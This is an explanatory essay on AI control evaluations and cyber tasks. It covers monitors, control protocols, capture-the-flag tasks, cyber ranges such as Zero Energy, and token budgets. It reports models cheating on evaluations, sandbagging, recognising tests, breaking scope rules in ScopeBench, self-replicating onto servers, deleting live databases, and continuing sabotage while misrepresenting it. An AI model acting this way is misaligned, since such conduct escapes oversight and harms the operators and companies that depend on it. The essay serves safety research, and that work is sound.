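# AI control evaluations and cyber tasks

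## What a control evaluation tests

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model tried to cause it. Most of these safeguards come from ordinary computer security: limits on what the model can access, monitoring, and people who can refuse or undo its actions. Testers instruct the model, or another model standing in for it, to attempt the harm. They then record how often the safeguards stop the attempt and how much useful work they obstruct.

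Such tests matter mainly for agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent with a password can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests leading models before and after their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes how developers turn a model into an agent by building a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools and helps it split a large task into smaller ones.

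### An agent that maintains servers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent installs updates, restarts crashed services, reads logs and clears full disks, often at night. The same network holds a database of customer records, which the agent does not need for this work. The company relies on three safeguards to keep the agent out of the database. The agent's account has no permission to log in to it. A second AI model reads the agent's commands and raises an alarm if it finds anything odd. An engineer must approve any change to the network's access rules and can suspend the agent.

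The second model and the engineer are both monitors. A monitor is a person, program or second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, during the run or afterwards. The company may also have the agent try out each update in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching other systems. These arrangements become part of a control protocol, a fixed set of rules for what an AI system may do, who or what checks it, and what happens after an alarm. For example, the protocol might let the agent restart a web server without approval, require the engineer's approval for a firewall change, and suspend the agent's account after any alarm until someone has read the log.

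The company worries that the agent may be misaligned. A misaligned model does not reliably act as its developers and users intend, or does not respect the limits they set. It need not be malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes two mundane ways a model can become misaligned. Developers may train it towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not improve the answers. The model may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, a maintenance agent rewarded in training for keeping services running might learn to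 treat an access rule as a fault to fix.

### Capability, alignment and control evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, such as whether the agent can break into the database. The testers build a copy of the network with invented customer records, tell the agent to get in, and give it as much help as they can. To test hacking skills, they mostly use capture-the-flag tasks, which an agent solves by finding a hidden string on a target system, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising longer attacks.

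A failure in such a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. For this reason, some evaluators test versions of a model that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Results also depend on the instructions and tools a model is given. UK AISI spent two weeks improving these for one leading model, without changing the model itself, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

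An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as whether an agent would break into a database unasked. Many researchers call this tendency propensity. The testers give the agent an ordinary maintenance job that doesn't mention the database, and might leave the database password where the agent will come across it. If the agent leaves the password alone in a few hundred runs, that is encouraging, but it may still use the password once in ten thousand. It may also behave well because it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2026 case in which the testing organisation Apollo Research examined one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models. The model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not consider its own results reliable evidence of alignment.

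Only a control evaluation tests whether the company's permissions, monitoring and staff would stop the agent if it tried to get at the customer records. The testers put these safeguards in place, instruct the agent to go after the records while it does its normal work, and see how far it gets. This has a good deal in common with a capability evaluation, including the instruction to attack, but the testers leave the obstacles in place because they are testing them. In a capability evaluation, they remove obstacles to find out the most the agent can do.

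The three tests line up fairly well with three conditions that Bengio and colleagues give for loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the access and opportunity. The theft of a customer database is far less serious, but it depends on the same three things. The company therefore needs a reassuring answer to only one of the three questions, provided it can trust that answer. It has little to fear from an agent that cannot break in, whatever its intentions, or from one that never would, whatever its permissions.

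The first two answers are becoming harder to rely on. "It cannot" stops being true as models improve, and "it would not" depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. The case for control evaluations rests largely on this. The company sets its own permissions, logs and approval rules and can inspect them, whereas nobody can yet infer a model's dispositions from its internal workings with much confidence.

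### Why testers assume a hostile model

In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model may be hostile and examine what would happen if it were, rather than trying to find out whether it is. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* justifies this assumption on the grounds that existing alignment methods cannot guarantee that an AI system's goals and actions match what people intend. Security staff already reason this way about people. A bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing its clerks of theft. If an auditor tries to push through a transfer with one signature and fails, the bank learns that its procedures stopped the attempt, but not whether its clerks are honest.

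If testers tell an agent to try to reach the customer records and the safeguards stop all two hundred attempts, the result doesn't show whether the agent would have tried unasked. It is therefore not evidence that the model is trustworthy, and a company that cites it as a reason to relax monitoring has misread it. If some attempts succeed, the company has been relying on the agent's good conduct, perhaps without noticing, but the model may still be trustworthy.

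A control evaluation tests the whole arrangement, of which the model is one part. Casper and Mindermann distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as filters and interfaces. They also extend the idea of system safety to the organisation, noting that when a company discovers worrying behaviour, the resulting risk depends in large part on its processes for responding. One company might escalate quickly, while another might play the behaviour down to get on with other priorities. A test that ends when the monitor raises an alert does not cover the company's response. Even if a good monitor flags the agent at three in the morning, the records may be gone if nobody looks until nine.

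The result also applies only to the combination of model, access and rules that was tested. If the company later gives the agent a database password so that it can run backups, the old result no longer applies. The same is true if the company switches to a more capable model, even if the rules stay the same.

UK AISI has sketched what relying on such a result would require. Its example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The argument that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive data depends on three claims. The first is that the red team, the people who play the attacker, drew out the model's full ability to steal data. The second is that the control measures work at least as well in real use as in the test. The third is that the developers were cautious when they extrapolated from the test to the likelihood of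 a leak.

Each of these can fail in the server example. The agent may attack less well than it could, which would make the arrangements look more effective than they are. UK AISI found that models can underperform on purpose when told to, though as of December 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted during testing. The engineer who read every alert during the week of the test may only skim them a few months later. Two hundred blocked attempts is also a small sample if the agent will run every night for years.

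When the monitor is also an AI model, nobody has verified its alignment either. The field of control developed around this problem, with work from 2023 onwards on how people and weaker but more trusted models might together oversee a stronger model they do not trust. Bengio and colleagues still called the field "nascent" in February 2026.

### Harm prevented and work preserved

A control evaluation weighs how much harm the arrangements prevent against how much of the agent's useful work they preserve. A result that gives only the first is close to meaningless, because the company can always increase safety by letting the agent do less. Switching the agent off, for example, would make the database perfectly safe from it but leave the servers unpatched.

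ControlArena, UK AISI's open-source collection of environments for control experiments, includes main tasks and side tasks. Main tasks are legitimate requests of the kind an agent would normally receive. In side tasks, the agent must attempt a specific harm without getting caught. For a maintenance agent, the main task might be to install the week's updates and the side task to copy the customer records. Testers can then check whether the agent installed the updates, whether it managed to copy the records, and how often the monitor flagged honest work.

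Every safeguard limits an agent's usefulness in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but a sandboxed agent cannot carry out tasks that require it to act on the outside world, such as maintaining live servers. Human approval is slow, and it is less dependable than it sounds because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, a tendency known as automation bias. An engineer who has to approve every command may well end up approving them all without checking them properly. The company would then have slowed the agent down and gained little protection. Because more oversight can reduce useful work without adding much safety, there is good reason to measure the two together.

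How much lost work is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the systems the AI works with are, which resources and channels it can access, and which actions it is allowed to take. An agent that maintains a test server with no customer data can do without most of the checks. For an agent that can reach the payment system, a company might reasonably accept many false alarms.

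### Control in the UK institute's research agenda

UK AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025, lists control under solutions, alongside safeguards and alignment. The three overlap in practice, but they are easiest to tell apart by where the danger comes from and at what point researchers hope to stop it.

Work on safeguards deals mainly with misuse, where the danger comes from a person. If a criminal asks a model to break into a database, safeguards should make the model refuse, block its answer, or get the criminal's account closed. To test them, the institute's staff pose as attackers and try to talk or trick the model into helping. Control and alignment work deals with danger that comes from the model itself. UK AISI made the same distinction in March 2025, when it was hiring for all three teams and described safeguards as countering misuse, and control and alignment as countering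 loss of control.

Alignment researchers want models that do not attempt harm, while control researchers want any attempt to fail. UK AISI's website describes the control question as how to oversee and control AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". Evaluators usually make the stronger assumption that the agent is doing its best to cause harm. Safeguards that hold against such an agent should usually hold against a careless one too, though a careless agent can also cause damage that someone playing an attacker would not think to try.

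One kind of case overlaps the work of both teams. An outsider may plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a log file on one of the company's servers, and so turn a well-behaved agent against its owner. The institute classes this as a safeguards problem because a person is behind it, but the effect on the company is much the same as if the agent had been misaligned all along, and the same permissions and monitors would have to deal with it.

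The institute's control team concentrates on agents that AI developers use inside their own organisations. This setting is more sensitive than a company's web servers because a model may have access to the code and infrastructure behind the next model. In May 2025 UK AISI wrote that leading developers had only minimal control protocols, which was arguably enough for the models of the time. By July 2026 UK AISI had a Control Red Team testing the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally.

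The institute does not present control as a permanent answer. It does not expect minimal protocols like those of 2025 to work against systems that are far better at evading them, and its alignment team assumes that any kind of oversight is likely to become unreliable for sufficiently capable systems. Safety would then depend heavily on whether the agent would try to cause harm, and not only on whether the company could stop it.

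## How cyber tasks for AI agents are built and scored

The better an agent is at attacking, the more a company's safeguards must withstand. Evaluators measure this ability with exercises on machines set up only for the test.

### One run, from instructions to score

The simplest exercise is the capture-the-flag task, which evaluators borrowed from competitions where human teams race to find hidden strings. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 such tasks.

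The run begins with a written instruction to capture the flag on a small website with a login page. The instruction includes the site's address on the test network. The agent also receives a copy of the website's code. This copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent can study the code but has to get into the running site to find the real flag.

The agent works in a sandbox running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. The website runs in a separate sandbox, which the agent can reach only over the network. The agent writes a command, the testing software runs it, and the agent reads the text output before writing the next command. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built kept only the instructions and its last three exchanges in memory, so it could lose track of something it had found ten commands earlier. Some newer set-ups condense the older history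 instead of dropping it.

Testers limit how long an agent can work on a task. The limit may be on commands, time, money or tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a version of the tasks for UK AISI's open-source testing software, allows three wrong flags and 30 messages by default, but testers can raise both limits.

A program compares the string the agent submits with the stored flag and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also gave the point if the flag appeared in the output of the agent's commands. Nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute favoured tests a computer can grade because it often has only a short time with a model before its release.

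Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that does nine-tenths of the work scores the same as one that never gets started. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues broke each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains a weakness. Four right answers out of five earn 0.8. The questions also serve as hints, so the researchers separately reported results for runs without them.

The same model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. If a model solves one task in all five runs and another in two of five, its success rate over the two tasks is 70%. Five runs is still a small number, since a model that solves a task half the time will fail all five about 3% of the time. The success rate also doesn't show how an agent got the flag, and UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

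An agent may score zero because the task is broken. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task, and an automatic check runs these scripts to confirm that the tasks still work. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package for building cyber tasks, encourages users to check their tasks in the same way. Users describe the task in one file and the machines in another, and can then create variants with different instructions or tools without rebuilding everything.

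### Challenges, software flaws and simulated networks

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's tasks from four competitions. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and forensics. Their difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

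Competition puzzles are a flawed test of AI because players post their solutions online, and a model may have learned them in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose recent tasks. Nearly half were published after the training cutoffs of all but one of their models, but they predate the cutoffs of 2026 models. The puzzles also differ from an office network. According to Ghanem, a typical challenge runs on Linux, involves at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, and contains few false trails.

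Tests of finding software flaws use real products instead of puzzles. In FrontierCyber, a test set from the security company Irregular, the agent gets a goal to achieve against current off-the-shelf software or hardware. Irregular plants no weakness and lays out no route, so the agent cannot rely on a published solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

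Tasks built on known flaws can overstate an agent's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, notes that the model scored 100% on one benchmark but 39% on a version without historical flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder, but such a large drop suggests that the model relied partly on memory for its perfect score.

Testing agents on real products makes more work for evaluators. There is no solution script to run, so when an agent finds no flaw, evaluators cannot easily tell whether it missed one or the product had none within its reach. If the agent does find a dangerous flaw, people are already using the software, so evaluators have to keep the flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

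Cyber ranges test whether an agent can complete a long attack. The best-known of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent has to explore, use what it finds on one machine to get into another, and try another route when one fails. Evaluators can count how many steps each attempt completes, which measures progress more finely than checking for a single flag.

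A range takes much more effort to build than a puzzle. Ghanem's list of requirements includes firewalls between machines, several operating systems, and clues that make sense across the whole network. Most people who could build one are busy defending real networks. Running a range can be fairly cheap by comparison. According to UK AISI figures reported by the news site The Decoder, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

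Other organisations have begun to publish ranges that anyone can use. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers several, and the AI systems in its tests also found weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't cover. Counting steps may therefore be misleading, because it assumes that the agent follows the builders' route, and a capable agent may find another.

### How the computing budget changes a score

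A success rate means little unless the token budget is also known. Until recently, evaluators could largely ignore the budget because models soon got stuck, and extra tokens raised the cost without improving results. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular published tests that allowed models far more tokens than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

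The runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, but a thorough evaluation needs many tasks and several repeats of each. Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two of ten $10 runs succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is very high with a tiny token budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

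The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the horizon of the leading models in mid-2026 at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the institute's set was 12 hours as of May 2026. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

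Larger budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on an international joint testing exercise, found that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with budget, but that most models levelled off within about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash kept solving tasks after 800. These findings are compatible with the institute's results if models differ in how well they recover from mistakes, and if a model that lacks the skill for a task cannot solve it by working longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports the first point, as it found that newer generations usually did better at large budgets because they could reach harder tasks.

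A low score can be hard to interpret in practice. If the success rate was still rising when the tokens ran out, the score is only a lower bound. If the rate had been flat for some time, more tokens would probably have helped little, though better tools or instructions might still have helped.

### From beginner's tasks to a hardened network

UK AISI grades the difficulty of its own capture-the-flag tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. In early 2024, the models it tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. By 2025, the average completion rate was 50%. That year, UK AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

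UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. This is an average over five runs per task, each with up to 50 million tokens. The institute had usually tested apprentice-level tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so the percentages for the two levels do not form a single trend.

The time horizon gives a more consistent comparison, because UK AISI limits the budget to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In May, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. By then the tasks were too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest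 tasks in every run, even with the token limit. Six tasks provide little evidence for any claim about long work, and without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

Ranges have therefore become more informative than single challenges for the strongest models. UK AISI has published these results:

| Range | Model | Complete solves | Progress, budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
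| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | average of 16 of 32 steps; up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | average of 22 of 32 steps; up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
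| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | median solve: 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | median solve: 15.4 hours, $168 |

No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that Mythos Preview could not finish it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. A later version of the model succeeded within weeks.

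Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute left a weak route for agents to find in its earlier ranges. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as having stronger security controls and no such route. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. UK AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time it was used.

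The five hours in that headline are the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months of building. That comparison doesn't show how human attackers would have done. A more informative comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes close to finishing The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. It might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

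The results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as Critical, the highest level on its cyber capability scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

### Why evaluators switch off cyber classifiers

UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. These include cyber classifiers, which block requests or actions that resemble an attack. If a classifier is on and the agent fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the classifier blocked it. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, on a July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations, likewise explains that the institute switches classifiers off to measure the most a model can do. UK AISI allowed internet access in that test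 partly for the same purpose, but did not allow it in the Zero Energy tests.

This number is useful even if the public never gets the unfiltered model. A developer has to know how dangerous a model could be before deciding how strong its filters need to be. Filters can also fail, and some people get a model with fewer of them. Thesis9 notes, for example, that OpenAI offers approved security professionals a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with monitoring still in place.

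The model had no safeguards when it scored twelve solves out of twelve, so the result does not measure what an ordinary customer could do with the released model. Measuring that would require a separate test of the safeguards.

### How ranges differ from defended networks

Unlike a real company, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no people or software watching for intruders, and they gave the agent access to the network from the start. UK AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

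Zero Energy closes part of this gap. It had automated security controls, but no security team to investigate alarms or shut the intruder out. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack either easier or harder, since a small network offers fewer ways in but takes less time to search. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a hardened network than about breaking into one. UK AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

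The main effect of having no defenders is that an agent doesn't have to work quietly. The Last Ones doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would trigger security alerts, however many, so it can try one conspicuous approach after another. On a real network, a security team might have cut the agent off after the first few alerts.

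## Why hacking tasks are used to test oversight

A cyber range without defenders measures how far an agent can get, but not whether anyone would have stopped it. Testers can turn the range into a control evaluation by adding monitors, limits on access and people who respond to alarms. They could also build such a test around bookkeeping or laboratory work. The reasons to choose hacking are the skills it exercises, how easy the results are to check, the need to judge what an agent may do, and the access agents already have in their ordinary jobs.

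### Attack skills and loss of control

An agent acting against its operators would need many of an attacker's skills, such as finding passwords and getting into other machines. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should therefore not treat Mythos Preview's hacking ability only as a misuse risk. They are more concerned about what the model might do if given a difficult goal, some autonomy and poorly enforced limits than about what a criminal might ask it to do.

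Much of the evidence concerns self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines. To stop such a system, operators would have to find and disable every copy. UK AISI tracks the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks were simplified, and UK AISI thought real-world success was unlikely at the time. UK AISI explains that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

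In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude refusals, which matters most for GPT-5.4 because it refused in more than half of its runs.

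The Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they copied the weights of Qwen, an open model. Qwen models also copied themselves. In one demonstration, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, without human help after the first instruction.

Every target had a single, easy weakness and no defences. Breaking in was often easier than replicating afterwards. One of the Qwen models took full control of the target in 64% of runs but produced a working copy of itself in only 19%. A test that ended with the break-in would have made that model look much closer to self-replication than it was.

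Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it gave conflicting results. They also found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would mean releasing an agent onto other people's machines. The experiments by Air and colleagues used newer models but have the same limitation.

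They also measure ability, not inclination. As of December 2025, UK AISI knew of no evidence that models spontaneously try to replicate, although Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves under pressure or after learning that they would be replaced. The overlap in skills is a good reason to find out how well an agent can attack before trusting the safeguards around it. It is a weaker reason to test a monitor on hacking specifically, since an agent could also harm its operators without attacking any computer.

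### Results that a program can check

A control evaluation needs a reliable record of which attempts succeeded. In the server example, testers could hide a flag among the invented customer records. If the agent submits the flag, it has reached the records and the safeguards have failed, whatever the agent or the monitor reports. This makes it practical to repeat a test hundreds of times with different safeguards.

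A missing flag does not prove that an agent followed the rules, since the agent can break one and still fail to submit the flag. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the security company dreadnode, has 30 tasks in which an agent can reach the flag only by breaking a stated rule. Eight models were tested in a total of 1,440 runs with the rules in force. Submitted flags proved violations in 227 runs. Another AI model judged the transcripts of the other runs and reported violations in 331 of them.

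In 46 of those 331 runs, the flag appeared in the transcript but the agent never submitted it. Some agents broke the rule, recognised this, and looked for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. In the other 285 runs, the agent broke the rule without finding the flag, for instance because the forbidden system returned an error.

The judge was somewhat too strict. An expert confirmed violations in 36 of 50 runs the judge had flagged and found none in 50 runs it had cleared. If that 72% rate holds generally, about 240 of the 331 flagged runs contained real violations, and flags alone caught only about half of all violations.

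Cheating can make flags misleading in capability tests too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, so the institute has people read transcripts before it publishes results. Outsiders cannot always repeat this check, because the institute withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Automatic checking is an advantage in control evaluations, which often focus on whether protected information leaked. It works less well for harm that doesn't involve a leak. If an agent looks through customer records but takes nothing, testers need access logs or a review of the transcript to discover it.

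### Permitted and forbidden attacks

Security professionals often attack systems with the owner's permission. A command that is part of their job on one server can be a crime on another. A monitor for an agent that does this work therefore needs information about the scope of the job. A monitor that only detects attacks, as a cyber classifier does, will raise alarms throughout an authorised test.

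Other jobs also raise the problem of telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, but less visibly. A maintenance agent may have good reason to read a configuration file but none to use a password it finds there. Hacking tasks let testers study this judgement by changing what the agent is allowed to do while keeping everything else the same.

Caldwell and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions for each of their 30 tasks. In one task, the agent examines a company's helpdesk system and has to recover a code from a ticket that its account cannot open. It can succeed by changing the ticket's owner. One version of the instructions allows any means, while the other forbids this change. The machines, the goal and the action that reaches the code are the same in both versions.

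The results also measure skill separately from restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks without restrictions and, when given rules, followed them in 70% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly as capable, solving 71% of the unrestricted tasks, but followed the rules in only 34% of runs. The two weakest models, which solved 12% of the unrestricted tasks, followed the rules in 76% and 87% of runs. This may be partly because a model that gets stuck early has fewer chances to break the rules. Rewriting the rules as a formal brief, with lists of what was in and out of scope, made no clear difference overall.

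People also find scope hard to judge. Five human reviewers read 100 transcripts to decide whether a violation had occurred, and they reached a unanimous verdict on only 68. The AI judge gave the same verdict on 67 of those 68, but it had a detailed list, written for each task, of what was forbidden and why. A company's monitor would often lack such a list. Testers who want to measure a monitor's errors need to decide in advance how to count cases on which experts disagree.

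ScopeBench's published runs compare models and do not test a company's safeguards. Caldwell and colleagues propose using it to test safeguards by keeping the model fixed and varying what surrounds it, for example by adding a human approval step or removing some of the agent's tools. If the agent then captured fewer flags under the restricted instructions, the safeguard would have prevented violations that otherwise succeeded. The unrestricted version permits the same actions, and a good monitor should let them through, so it could show how much legitimate work the safeguard blocks.

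### Agents that already have access

These tests are more urgent because agents already work outside sealed environments. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI run commands, edit files and use the network on developers' machines. The paper cites a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup.

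AI companies have more to lose from the agents they use internally. UK AISI planned to focus its control experiments on four kinds of harm these agents could cause: stealing a model's weights, stealing secrets such as passwords, running an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, and sabotaging safety research. The first three are security breaches, which a cyber range can imitate fairly directly. The institute also considered building ranges with different levels of protection around a model's weights.

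These agents are dangerous because they already have access that the attackers in many cyber tests lack. An agent with a valid password does not have to break in, and its login looks normal. If a cyber range starts the agent outside the network, the agent may spend most of its steps on obstacles that an internal agent would never meet. For a control evaluation, it makes more sense to start the agent inside the network, with the permissions of its actual job, and see whether anyone notices when it misuses them.

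### Research sabotage as a contrasting case

The most serious objection to hacking tasks is that they represent some harms much better than others. The theft of a database is a single event, and testers can say when it happened. But an agent trying to undermine safety research could run a poorly designed experiment, leave out an awkward result or choose a weak monitor for the next model. It might not need any forbidden access, and the damage might not show for months.

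UK AISI wrote 297 test scenarios for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026. In each scenario, a model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task alone. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the graders' findings.

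The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in this way. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders reported a few cases, but the reviewers attributed all of them to grading errors.

In a second test, another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, and the tested model had to continue as if the earlier reasoning and actions were its own. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its output misrepresented what it was doing in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why. In practice, an agent would rarely take over a sabotage attempt already in progress, though it could happen where several models share a project.

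An earlier round of this work shows how much harder the grading is than in a hacking task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested GPT-5 and three older Claude models. For each scenario, they had to tell the AI grader what good work and sabotage would look like. They never confirmed a case of sabotage, so they had no real examples for tuning the grader. Human reviewers checked some of the transcripts the grader had flagged and found only false alarms. In most of these, the model had made a poor choice but given a reasonable justification, as a skilled saboteur presumably would too. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

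Both rounds suggest that testers would struggle to measure a monitor's success rate on research, because they would first have to establish which transcripts contained sabotage. Testers could instruct a model to commit sabotage, as in other control evaluations, but they would still have to decide how much damage a slightly worse experiment had done. Because both rounds were alignment evaluations, they do not show that a monitor that works well on hacking would fail on research.

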